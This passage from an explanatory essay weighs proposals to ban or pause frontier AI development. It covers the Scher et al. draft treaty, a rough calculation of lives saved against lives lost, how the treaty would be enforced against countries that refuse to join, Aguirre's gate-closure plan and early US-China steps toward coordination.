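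Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They expect the restrictions to affect few people, since the leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 researchers and only hundreds may be critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many of them work on methods that improve models of every kind. The restrictions would be hardest to enforce against a few people developing an entirely new approach on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues admit that such work might escape notice.

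### What people would give up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a ban would deprive people of benefits. They argue that governments should not accept even a 10% chance of human extinction, and that a short pause might end before anyone solves the alignment problem.

Whether a ban would save lives on balance depends heavily on how long it lasts. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that unrestricted AI would immediately halve that number, which is extremely optimistic, and that a ban would remove a 10% risk of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. The ban would then save 820 million lives in expectation and lose 30 million for each year it lasted, so it would save more than it lost if it lasted up to 27 years. If the risk were 1%, the limit would be just under three years. This rough calculation leaves out future generations, which would greatly strengthen the case for waiting,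 and the chance that a ban would fail, which would weaken it.

Even under assumptions this favourable to AI, someone who accepts the 10% estimate should support a long ban that works. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably support a ban of a few years to allow time to prepare, but oppose one of a few decades. People therefore disagree mostly about how large the danger is and whether a ban would work.

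### Countries that refuse

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members would sell AI chips only to one another, which gives other countries a strong reason to join. This would work well on countries that depend on imports, but it would not affect the chips they already have. For countries that still refuse to join, the draft proposes sanctions, then sabotage by cyberattack and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate against one another for such strikes if they were necessary and proportionate.

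A country outside the agreement would not have accepted its terms. Scher and colleagues base the right to strike such a country on self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one. Striking a nuclear-armed country could also start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues answer that states would act against a threat to their survival with or without a treaty, and that written rules would make such attacks rarer and more limited. That is plausible if every government believes the threat is real, but if only some do, the rules could give a powerful country a pretext for an attack.

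Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes starting with less force. In its "Example implementation of a gate closure", the US government asks every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. It then urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse. This gives rivals a reason to cooperate without threatening anyone, but a single unwilling major power could end the ban.

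Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign their agreement, and describe stages that could lead to it. The early stages include direct lines of communication between American and Chinese officials, advance notice of large training runs, and joint work on ways to inspect chips. The hotline that the White House announced in September would be one such step. The two governments could take the other steps without first agreeing on whether they want a cap or where to set it.
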